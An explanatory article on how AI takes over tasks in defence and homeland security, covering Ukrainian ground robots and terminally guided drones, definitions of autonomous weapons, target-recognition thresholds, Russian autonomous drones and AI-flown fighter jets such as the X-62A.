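# Artificial intelligence in defence and homeland security: which human tasks machines have taken over, and who still decides

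## What does it mean for a machine to take over a soldier's task?

Armed forces and security agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for work that soldiers, pilots, sailors, analysts and border guards used to do unaided. The software steers vehicles, labels objects in video, proposes targets, aims guns at incoming missiles and compares faces at airports. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, drones now carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, though most of them still depend on a link to a human operator. "AI" is a loose term for such different systems, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should name the system they mean, because a criticism of one military system often does not apply to another. Naming the task also helps, because a machine rarely takes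 over a soldier's whole job.

### A guard post in Ukraine

In 2025 a Ukrainian unit sent a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun to a contested crossroads to do the work of an infantry team. The vehicle, a Droid TW 12.7 from the Ukrainian company DevDroid, held off Russian advances for 45 days, according to the army corps cited by Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*. Such positions normally need three to six soldiers, according to Antena 3's *Soldații ruși, ținuți șase săptămâni la distanță de o ”armă secretă*, a Romanian account of the unit commander's interview with The Telegraph.

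The machine took over the most dangerous part of the job completely, so no Ukrainian soldier stood at the crossroads. An operator about 10 kilometres away shared the driving with the vehicle's software, which crossed rough ground automatically, according to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*. People at a command post asked for each change of position, the commander, Mykola Zinkevych, explained in an interview summarised in UNIAN's *Роботи не кровоточать*. Aerial drones detected movement and sent targeting data to the operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). The operator also controlled the gun. TechRadar's *'Not 300 but almost'* reports that Ukrainian forces are unwilling to automate the selection of targets, and Zinkevych told Kottasová and colleagues that a human must always make the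 final decision. Every two days the vehicle drove back to a crew about 4 kilometres behind the line, who changed its batteries and serviced and reloaded the gun. This took four hours at first, and two after the unit bought spare batteries.

These accounts trace back to the unit, its parent corps and the manufacturer. They agree on who did what, but their dates do not quite fit together. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) puts the episode in the summer, yet UNIAN says the company that ran the robot was founded in September. The 45-day figure is best read as the unit's own claim.

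The robot took soldiers out of the line of fire, but much of the work moved elsewhere. The same is true of drone strikes. By CSIS's count, it takes three to six people to hit one target with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot flies through its onboard camera. The team consists of a pilot for each drone in the package, someone who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack in which three aerial drones and two armed ground vehicles killed a five-man Russian squad. No Ukrainian infantry took part, but drone operators controlled all five machines.

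### The targeting cycle and the loop

Military staffs break an attack into a sequence, the targeting cycle. The American version for fleeting targets runs "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", and soldiers often call it the kill chain. In plainer words, with the part that software can now do:

| Step | What has to happen | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Notice that something is there | Flag shapes in drone or satellite imagery |
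| Identify | Establish what it is, and whose | Attach a label such as "tank" |
| Track | Keep hold of its position | Follow the object from frame to frame |
| Choose | Decide whether to attack it, and with what | Rank targets and courses of action |
| Attack | Deliver the force | Steer the weapon over the last stretch (terminal guidance) |
| Assess | See what happened and whether to strike again | Compare images from before and after |

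Decision-support software sorts data and proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. Wood and colleagues date it to the 1970s, when programmers built it by hand from decision trees. Current versions learn patterns from data.

A person can hold one of three positions relative to this cycle. With a person *in the loop*, the weapon attacks only what that person has approved. A person *on the loop* watches the weapon and can stop it. When people are *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these positions to semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

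A person described as "in the loop" or "on the loop" may have less control than the label suggests. A pilot who fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft is in the loop, even if the pilot can do nothing after launch. A supervisor on the loop needs time and a working connection to intervene. If an attack lasts three seconds, or jamming cuts the link, the supervisor is effectively out of the loop.

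### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A military machine may have nobody aboard, steer itself, or select its own targets. These properties can occur separately, but public debate tends to conflate them. The Droid at the crossroads had no crew and could do some of its own steering, but a person chose its targets. A cruise missile fired at fixed coordinates steers itself all the way to a place that somebody chose beforehand. A warship's automatic gun sits among hundreds of sailors, but in automatic mode it selects its own targets. Only this last property makes a weapon autonomous. According to the Turkish news site Anews, what these weapons do matters more than what they look like, many military drones are not autonomous, and some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

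The usual starting point is the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which also specifies which senior officials must approve such weapons. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator, even if the operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Its software may find, identify, track and prioritise targets, time the shot and home in on the target. As long as an operator chooses the targets, a machine can therefore do most of the work in the table above without the weapon becoming autonomous.

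Whether a weapon counts as autonomous then depends on what "select" means. The Department of Defense accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. A munition sent against that formation is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same munition sent to search a valley for any tank of that model is autonomous. Autonomy in this sense depends partly on the order a commander gives.

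Some cases fall near the line between the categories. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade launching a swarm of drones at a tank formation sighted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and Tan finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones may then hunt them one by one. A real example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, which circles while it waits for a target. The Harpy targets enemy radars and can circle for up to two and a half hours. *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (2021), in the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, places it between the categories. Under the Pentagon's test, the Harpy looks autonomous whenever its crew specifies only "radars", because that is a class of target. Mines arguably fit the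 wording too, but the directive exempts them.

Other governments define autonomy differently, and there is no agreed international definition. In 2011 the British defence ministry reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher level intent and direction". *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, objects that this comes close to requiring general intelligence. A government that uses such a demanding definition could accept a ban on autonomous weapons without giving up anything it owns. A ban that used the American definition and made no exceptions would cover guns that have protected warships for decades.

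A 2019 Red Cross report, quoted in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, found no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems. Transformer compares the range to that between a car with cruise control and one that drives itself. Diplomats have not clarified the distinction, because they rely on phrases such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". Tan recounts that American officials left this phrase vague on purpose because the right level varies with the situation.

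A newer dispute is over which parts of a system count as the weapon. CSIS argues that software which assigns targets to many drones should count as one, because the decision to strike is increasingly made there. If so, a program in a command post could be an autonomous weapon even if none of the drones it directs is one. The question is current in Washington, where a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days.

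### How software labels an image

Automatic target recognition increasingly handles the early steps of the cycle, finding and identifying targets, and most new versions use a learned classifier. A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. The classifier, usually a neural network, multiplies these numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple cut-off and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces one raw score for each label the developers have chosen, such as *tank*, *truck* and *empty ground*.

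Developers set the weights by training the network on thousands of pictures that people have already labelled. After each batch, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody writes down what a tank looks like, so the network ends up with whatever patterns separated the labels in the training pictures, which may include coincidences such as snow on the ground.

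A standard formula then turns the raw scores *z* into confidence scores that add up to 1:

confidence in label *i* = e^(*z*ᵢ) ÷ (sum of e^(*z*) over all labels)

Raw scores of 3 for tank, 1 for truck and 0 for empty ground give confidences of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The first can be read as an 84 percent chance that the object is a tank only if somebody has checked that, in conditions like those of the mission, about 84 in 100 objects given a tank confidence of around 0.84 really are tanks. Engineers call confidences that pass this check calibrated. Fog, camouflage or an unfamiliar camera angle can spoil the calibration while the confidences stay high. The formula also divides all the confidence among the available labels. This network has no label for a tractor, so it will label a tractor as a tank, a truck or empty ground, sometimes with high confidence.

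The software reports a target when the score passes a threshold that people choose. In an invented example, a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are tanks. At a threshold of 0.5, the software reports 95 of the tanks and 200 other things, so about one alert in three is right. At 0.9, it reports 70 tanks and 10 other things, so seven alerts in eight are right, but it misses 30 tanks. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed targets, and reducing both requires a better classifier or a better sensor.

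How common the targets are matters just as much. If only 10 of the 10,000 objects are tanks, the same software at the same strict threshold reports 7 tanks and still about 10 other objects, so most of its alerts are wrong. Test results from a range with many tanks may therefore be a poor guide to how reliable the alerts are in countryside with many tractors and few tanks.

The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. A false positive takes up some of an analyst's time if an analyst checks every alert, but if the weapon fires without review, it can kill the people in a tractor mistaken for a target. A ship's crew under missile attack may still prefer a low threshold, because a single undetected missile could sink the ship.

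### From mines to learned vision

Weapons that strike without a person choosing the target are much older than computers. In the nineteenth century, navies used contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. In 1943 Germany and the United States brought into service torpedoes that homed in on propeller noise. Around 1980 the US Navy began fitting ships with the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can detect, track and fire on incoming missiles by itself. The Harpy, which homes in on radar beams, appeared within about 15 years. These weapons respond to crude signals like contact, noise, a fast object on radar or a radar beam, so they were mostly limited to hitting ships, missiles and radars. Landmines are an exception, since they can kill anyone who steps on them.

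When the United States began firing missiles from Predator drones in 2001, a crew flew the aircraft remotely with support from analysts, and target selection was no more automated than before. The analysts soon had more video than they could watch. Image classifiers improved sharply after 2012, and in 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to have them label drone footage. CSIS reports that automatic target recognition is already routine in Ukraine, though no army has yet fielded a drone that handles everything from navigation to the strike on its own. Older systems could respond only to crude signals, but developers can now train a classifier to recognize anything a camera can see, including people.

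### Homeland security

Homeland security is the protection of a country's own territory and population outside war. It covers border and customs control, airport screening, counterterrorism, coastguard work, disaster response, and the protection of power grids and other infrastructure. The term became common in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Much of the software is the same as the military's. For example, a face-matching system at an airport gate also produces a score and applies a threshold.

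Soldiers at war and officers at home work under very different laws. In an armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of who they are, without waiting for a threat, so long as they distinguish them from civilians, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. At home, human rights law and national constitutions apply. Officers may generally use lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life. To arrest someone, they need grounds for suspecting that particular person, and a judge can later examine those grounds. Borders are a partial exception, where American officers, for instance, may search luggage without a warrant or any suspicion. A false match by software at home will usually lead to a search, a missed flight or a wrongful arrest, which the person can contest afterwards if they learn that software was the reason.

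## How does an attack drone reach its target without a pilot?

Most attack drones in Ukraine still have a pilot for most of the flight. Armies have mainly automated the last few hundred metres, where the radio link is most likely to fail. With this automation, called terminal guidance, software steers the drone to a target that a person has chosen. In a few newer drones, the software also appears to choose the target.

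### Why jamming led to automation

The pilot of a first-person-view drone needs a radio link to receive video and send steering commands. In *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officers, Kateryna Bondar writes that Russia uses portable jammers to protect a valuable vehicle or position within about 200 to 300 metres, and larger equipment to disrupt signals over much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers frequently cut off Ukrainian drones as well.

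Hills and buildings also block the signal, and even a working link can lag by two to three seconds. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour travels 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the truck has already left.

The main function of AI on these drones is to overcome jamming, Bondar says in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), the transcript of a public event. A simpler solution is the fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin cable that carries the video and commands, so there is no radio link to jam. Ukrainian manufacturers claim ranges of up to 40 or 50 kilometres, but the weight of the cable reduces the payload. Both armies turned to such drones in 2024 and early 2025 because machine vision was not yet working well enough, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025).

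### A strike from launch to impact

In a strike with terminal guidance, as in any other, the pilot launches the drone and steers it by video towards the target area. With VGI-9, one of the most widely used Ukrainian guidance systems, the screen also shows how badly jamming is affecting the link. The pilot can then switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone.

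Next the pilot searches for the target, confirms it by eye and marks it. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated this step to CSIS with a moving truck. The pilot flipped one switch, a red square closed around the truck, and the software took over the steering. It typically steers for the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*. To defeat a portable jammer, the pilot has to mark the target before the drone comes within the jammer's range of 200 to 300 metres.

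The software then finds the truck again in each new frame and corrects the drone's course to keep the truck where it should be in the view. If the truck drifts left, the drone turns left. The Fourth Law uses one algorithm for tracking and another for flying, while a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

None of this requires a radio link. While the link holds, a VGI-9 pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weaker part of a tank. If the link fails, the drone carries on and strikes, and the pilot cannot call off the attack even if an ambulance pulls up beside the truck. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon is still semi-autonomous because a person selected the truck.

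Developers have extended the method to bombs. The operator of a heavy bomber drone locks on to a target and releases a munition, which a module called FireFly steers as it falls. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine gives its heavy bombers precision without single Western guidance kit* (2026) puts the module's accuracy at 0.5 to 2 metres.

### Where the lock fails

Simple tracking software follows a patch of pixels, so it can lose the target when a shadow or a line of trees changes those pixels. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then veers off at the last minute and hits a pile of debris. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent for *AI drones in Ukraine* that his software recognises the vehicle itself and so can keep tracking it through shadow and tree cover.

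Rain, fog and darkness degrade the camera's picture. In a Ukrainian test that the Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred the camera of a small attack drone and sent the drone off course for about 20 minutes. It then corrected itself and found the practice target, a parked car.

Decoys such as inflatable tanks can fool the pilot as well as the software, and if the pilot marks a decoy as the target, the drone will home in on it. Bondar says AI can detect decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But she also lists both among the most pressing problems for target recognition, and reports that engineers must keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its disguises.

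Sources disagree about how far away the software can recognise a target. CSIS gives an average of 1 kilometre in combat and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that the cameras on first-person-view drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. Different cameras may explain part of the gap, since many of these drones carry cheap analogue ones.

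Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software could distinguish a tank from a person, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian. This limitation would matter much more if the drone, rather than a pilot, picked the target.

### How much more often do guided drones hit?

The best-known figures come from Bondar's study. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from around 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent. The chance of at least one hit from *n* drones, each with hit rate *p*, is

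1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

if the attempts are independent. The number of drones needed for a 90 percent chance then falls quickly as the hit rate rises:

| Hit rate per drone | Drones needed | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15 | 91% |
| 30% | 7 | 92% |
| 50% | 4 | 94% |
| 75% | 2 | 94% |

Bondar compares using one or two drones per target with using eight or nine. These numbers fit the formula if a commander accepts about a three-in-four chance of hitting the target, which takes eight or nine drones if each has a 15 percent chance of a hit, but only one if that chance is 75 percent.

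It is generous to assume that drones fail independently, because whatever defeats the first may also defeat the second. Suppose that fog or a decoy makes every drone miss on one mission in five, and that each drone hits 94 percent of the time on the other missions. The average hit rate is still 75 percent, but sending a second drone raises the chance of at least one hit only to 80 percent, and a tenth adds practically nothing.

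The figures rest on interviews. Frontline operators told Bondar that most missions with small, cheap drones succeeded 10 to 15 percent of the time. She writes that interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed on the higher range. Some of these companies sell the technology. The study doesn't report how many launches and hits the range is based on, or break the results down by target, weather or pilot. It counts a strike within a "reasonable radius" as good enough, so a hit may disable a tank without destroying it.

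According to the same study, highly skilled pilots already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time when flying by hand, so the automatic mode would multiply their success rate by roughly 1.4 to 2.7. Units with less experienced pilots gain more, and those pilots can learn the automatic mode in less than a day.

The reported hit rate of 70 to 80 percent is also doubtful because terminal guidance cannot help a drone that is shot down or jammed before it can lock on. If a quarter of the drones are lost this way, the overall hit rate cannot exceed 75 percent. The reported rate therefore implies either that nearly all drones arrive or that the interviewees counted only those that locked on. The manufacturer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said that Ukrainian forces struggled to bring quadcopters with machine vision within range. He called the technology "raw", and the institute concluded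 in June 2025 that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

Of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine contracted in 2024, Bondar could identify only 10,000 with AI guidance, about 0.5 percent, though she told Breaking Defense that the real number might be much higher. She estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Breaking Defense calculated that this would increase killing power twelve-fold, which looks far too high. If half of a fixed number of drones went from a hit rate of 15 percent to one of 75 percent, the average hit rate would triple to 45 percent.

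Later claims come mostly from developers. Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent with his company's product, but called the result preliminary. RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, reports a trial in which the first ten launches with The Fourth Law's module all hit. That is encouraging, but a system that hits 75 percent of the time would do the same in about one of every 18 such trials, and a trial does not reproduce the losses of combat. When the manufacturer Vyriy began fitting the module to its drones in 2025, the companies claimed two to four times as many hits, and Defence Matters noted that no independent test data had appeared. Censor.NET's *8-inch UB60D FPV drone with autonomous terminal guidance system codified* reports that the makers of another drone claimed the same increase in 2026.

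A July report by DroneXL (2026) describes a drone with the module that can lock on to a target from up to 1,000 metres away, even a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. By October, dozens of Ukrainian units were using The Fourth Law's own drone, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Use has grown, but it may have grown less than Azhnyuk forecast. In September 2025 he said that most frontline drones would have similar systems within six to nine months, according to Ukraine's Arms Monitor.

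Terminal guidance probably substantially improves the odds of hitting a target that is moving or protected by jamming, especially for an average pilot. The fourfold figure is better treated as what a good unit might achieve under good conditions.

### Flying without satellites

Jammers also overpower satellite navigation signals, a bigger problem for drones that fly far. One substitute is visual odometry, in which software measures how the ground shifts between camera frames and adds up the shifts to estimate how far and in which direction the drone has flown. The errors also add up, so an error of 1 percent over 200 kilometres puts the drone 2 kilometres off. To correct this drift, the software can compare the camera's view with stored satellite images and terrain data.

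Both methods need recognisable features on the ground. The American manufacturer Skydio told CSIS that its visual navigation originally worked only below 30 metres, because it could find too few usable features from higher up. Better software and more data raised the limit to 300 metres.

Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. Their routes usually have more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, and an industry representative told Bondar that some of the advanced models use machine vision to stay on course. But the Lyutyi, which reportedly carried out up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian refineries, is steered mainly by an operator on its final approach. Ukrainian officials would not tell Bondar how the operator's link to the drone survives at that distance.

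Deep-strike drones spend much of their flight over Russian cities, which is a reason to keep a person involved. The Kyiv Independent sees no chance that Ukraine will soon let them select their own targets. An expert interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error during a drone's 200-kilometre flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

### One operator, several drones

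A pilot who steers by hand can fly one drone at a time. If software does the flying, one person could in principle direct many, and Azhnyuk hopes full autonomy would multiply Ukraine's drone forces by 100. However, the term "swarm" covers several quite different arrangements.

The simplest arrangement is a shared control panel. According to *New Russian Drones “Reshape” Ukraine War; AI-Powered Autonomy Outmaneuvers Kiev’s Defenses*, an opinion piece in EurAsian Times, one operator can launch Russia's Artemis-10 drones in turn from a mobile launcher and manage them from a single panel. Another is the mothership, a larger drone that carries smaller ones. In May 2025, Ukraine announced that it had tested in battle a mothership that could deliver two attack drones over 300 kilometres. The Institute for the Study of War considered its effectiveness and degree of autonomy unclear.

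In a true swarm, the drones communicate, divide the work and adjust to one another. CSIS reports that Ukraine had run only small experiments with this by March 2025. Russia has sent out its V2U, an attack drone with an onboard computer, in groups of two to six. Their wings have different colours so that the drones can recognise each other by camera, without radio signals that an enemy could jam or detect. The colours may help a drone keep its place in the group, but they are not evidence that the drones divide targets among themselves.

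### Has a drone already chosen its own target?

Claims that an attack drone has reached its target without a pilot go back at least to Libya in 2020. A United Nations panel of experts reported in March 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating fighters with drones and other weapons, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that carries explosives. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. It did not describe a particular attack in which a Kargu-2 chose its target, or say that one had killed anyone. The report documents that the weapon was in Libya, but the claim that it attacked on its own is inferred from what the panel believed it could do.

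The evidence on Russia's V2U is better. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, and by mid-May Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day, according to the Ukrainian expert Serhii Beskrestnov, cited in Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukrainian technicians took captured V2Us apart and found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects, but no equipment for an operator to control them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* infers from these findings and the drones' behaviour in battle that they select targets independently.

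It can be hard to tell from outside whether a drone or its operator chooses the target, as with Ukraine's Hornet. Nick Brown of the defence publisher Janes says in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) that Ukraine can launch hundreds of them towards a rough area and let AI direct them onto military targets as they find them. But footage from a Ukrainian unit, described in Forsal.pl's *Ukraina demoluje logistykę Rosjan jak nigdy. To zasługa dronów Hornet*, shows the software marking possible targets in green and turning one red only after the operator has picked it. A satellite link makes this possible at long range. The two accounts are compatible if Brown means that AI finds and tracks the targets, and in that case the Hornet, as this unit uses it, is semi-autonomous.

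Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the country had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The same article reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. "Autonomous mode" could also describe a drone finishing an attack on a target its pilot had marked, so the phrase alone does not establish whether the pilot or the drone chose the target.

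The most detailed case is a Russian attack on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which the New York Times investigated. A small Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe that no person picked the final target. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The Molniya drones that the investigators examined had cameras but no antennas for an operator's commands. The drones' small Nvidia computers were not encrypted, so the investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code, which they say showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to attack, including propane tanks.

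Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that missing antennas would not be enough to show that AI guided a drone, because a drone can also follow a fixed route to fixed coordinates. The code is the important evidence, and it comes from Ukrainian officials and experts. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed that it had made the computers. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article.

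The drone did not hit its presumed target, a propane tank. Tom's Hardware reports that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The claim that it had selected the tank is therefore an inference from its programming, and the immediate cause of the deaths was a flying error.

Whether this drone was an autonomous weapon depends again on what counts as the target. Russian operators had sent it to a particular petrol station. If the station was the target, people chose it and the software chose only where on the site to strike. If the target was whichever propane tank the software recognised on arrival, the drone selected it from a class of objects, which makes it autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. People in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition.

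## Can software fly a combat aircraft?

Software first flew a real jet in mock close combat in 2023, with pilots aboard who could switch it off. The task is harder than terminal guidance on a small drone, which has to keep one truck in view for a few seconds. A fighter has to outmanoeuvre an opponent, often near the limits of what the aircraft can withstand. The US Air Force has since ordered uncrewed jets, which fired their first missiles in 2026 at computer-generated targets.

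### How software learns to dogfight

Researchers have worked on programs for air combat since the 1950s, often by writing out the rules a pilot follows. The newer method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and shifts towards the actions that bring the highest reward. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Lockheed Martin team taught a program to fly a simulated F-16 this way.

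Fifty times per simulated second, the program received the position, speed and attitude of both aircraft and set its own control surfaces and throttle. It did damage by pointing its nose at the opponent. An opponent inside a cone 2 degrees wide, between 500 and 3,000 feet ahead, lost health at this rate:

damage per second = (3000 − distance in feet) ÷ 2500

Holding the opponent in the cone at 500 feet therefore did damage five times as fast as at 2,500 feet. But an untrained program that moves the controls at random almost never gets an opponent into such a narrow cone, so it has almost nothing to learn from. The team added smaller rewards and penalties to guide it towards that position. One was a penalty of (*angle* ÷ 180)^(4/9), where the angle is how far the nose points away from the opponent. The penalty is 0.73 at 90 degrees, 0.28 at 10 degrees and zero when the nose points straight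 at the target. Another penalty grew to 4 as the aircraft sank towards 1,000 feet, the height at which the simulator counted it as lost.

These formulas shaped how the program fought. Two versions, trained as "shooters", got no bonus for sitting behind the opponent, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. The team rewarded a third version for staying behind the opponent, as pilots learn to do. A separate program chose among the three versions ten times a second.

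The program first trained against simple scripted opponents. Once it won more than half its fights, the team added harder opponents, including earlier copies of itself, and matched it most often with those it struggled to beat. Each of the three versions took up to a month to reach its best performance.

### The AlphaDogfight trials

The Lockheed program came second of eight in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Falco, from a small company called Heron Systems, won in August 2020. According to Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the contest, Heron trained Falco on at least 4 billion examples against 102 other programs. The examples were more likely single moments within fights than the billions of dogfights the magazine also mentions, because it puts Falco's experience at 30 years of flying, which is less than a billion seconds.

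Falco then won all five simulated duels against "Banger", an F-16 instructor with more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft. It won mostly with quick, very accurate shots as the two aircraft first met, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), an account by the laboratory that staged the event.

The simulator gave Falco its opponent's exact position, speed and direction of turn, without the errors of a real sensor. Banger's virtual-reality headset was meant to show the same information, so Falco's advantage within the contest was mainly how precisely it could use the data. No aircraft gets such data about an enemy in war, and DeMay and colleagues list "perfect state information" among the contest's unrealistic features.

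The simulation also favoured the software by allowing moves that American training rules forbid, such as passing within 500 feet of the other aircraft or taking near head-on shots. Both aircraft broke these rules routinely, but Banger told Aviation Week that habits from training made such moves uncomfortable. Banger felt none of the forces of a hard turn, which would limit a human pilot in a real fight. Falco was handicapped because it could not learn during the event. In the last duel Banger took the fight down towards the minimum altitude, where Heron's earlier programs had been lost in almost half of their defensive situations. Heron had corrected this weakness, and Falco won.

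### From the simulator to a real jet

A program that flies well in a simulator may fail in an aircraft, because the simulator never matches real air and real sensors exactly. Changing the computer can also affect how the program performs. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on two kinds of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by about one part in a million. The networks made fifty decisions a second, and over a whole fight these differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team solved this by cutting off the last decimals.

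To test learned programs in flight, DARPA and the Air Force used the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. The first flights took place in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock duels with a crewed F-16 for two weeks. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the testers started with defensive flying and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour.

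Two pilots sat in the X-62A and could disconnect the software, but they never had to during the dogfights, according to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. They could fly a revised program within hours because the jet's safety trip system disconnects the software if the aircraft leaves preset limits.

Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the software won, saying the purpose was to show that such tests could be safe. The Air Force later disclosed that the X-62A and its opponent were exchanging data throughout, according to TWZ's *X-62A Toting Infrared Search And Track Pod Used Its AI ‘Brain’*, so the software still had information that an enemy would not share. The flights are good evidence that learned software can control a fighter through violent manoeuvres, but they do not show that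 it would beat a pilot in a real fight.

Engineers have also built limits that do not depend on what the program has learned. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of one such method, the control barrier function. In a simplified form, let *h* be the aircraft's height above a chosen floor. The software then enforces

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*a* × *h*

where *a* is a constant that engineers choose. If *a* is 0.1 per second, an aircraft 1,000 feet above the floor may sink at up to 100 feet per second, but at 100 feet above the floor it may sink at only 10. When a command would break the rule, the software substitutes the closest command that obeys it. In September 2024 the X-62A passed all 14 test points, including some in which a pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. A person was flying in those tests. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School also tested enhanced rules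 meant to hold an autonomous aircraft within limits, according to Kohler, in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

### Finding an opponent that does not cooperate

More recent trials have tackled the problem that AlphaDogfight left out. In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab let Centaur, a program from the German company Helsing, fly a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. The trials covered combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they cannot see. Centaur manoeuvred the jet and signalled to the pilot when to fire, according to Helsing (2025). In the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D and tracked it with sensor data, Breaking Defense reports. The testers varied speeds, angles and starting positions to see whether the program could adapt. A safety pilot was on standby, according to the trade site Airframer.

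The X-62A took a similar step in April 2026. An infrared pod under the jet detected the heat of a T-38 trainer, and the software used the pod's data to steer the jet into position for an attack. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so readers cannot calculate a success rate. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* calls these the first of their kind, which is doubtful given the Gripen flights a year earlier. Lockheed and the Test Pilot School have also flown software that dodges missiles, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*.

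### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The American programme to put such software into service is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), which is developing uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The two models so far are the FQ-42A Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44A Fury from Anduril. Their prototypes, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025 respectively.

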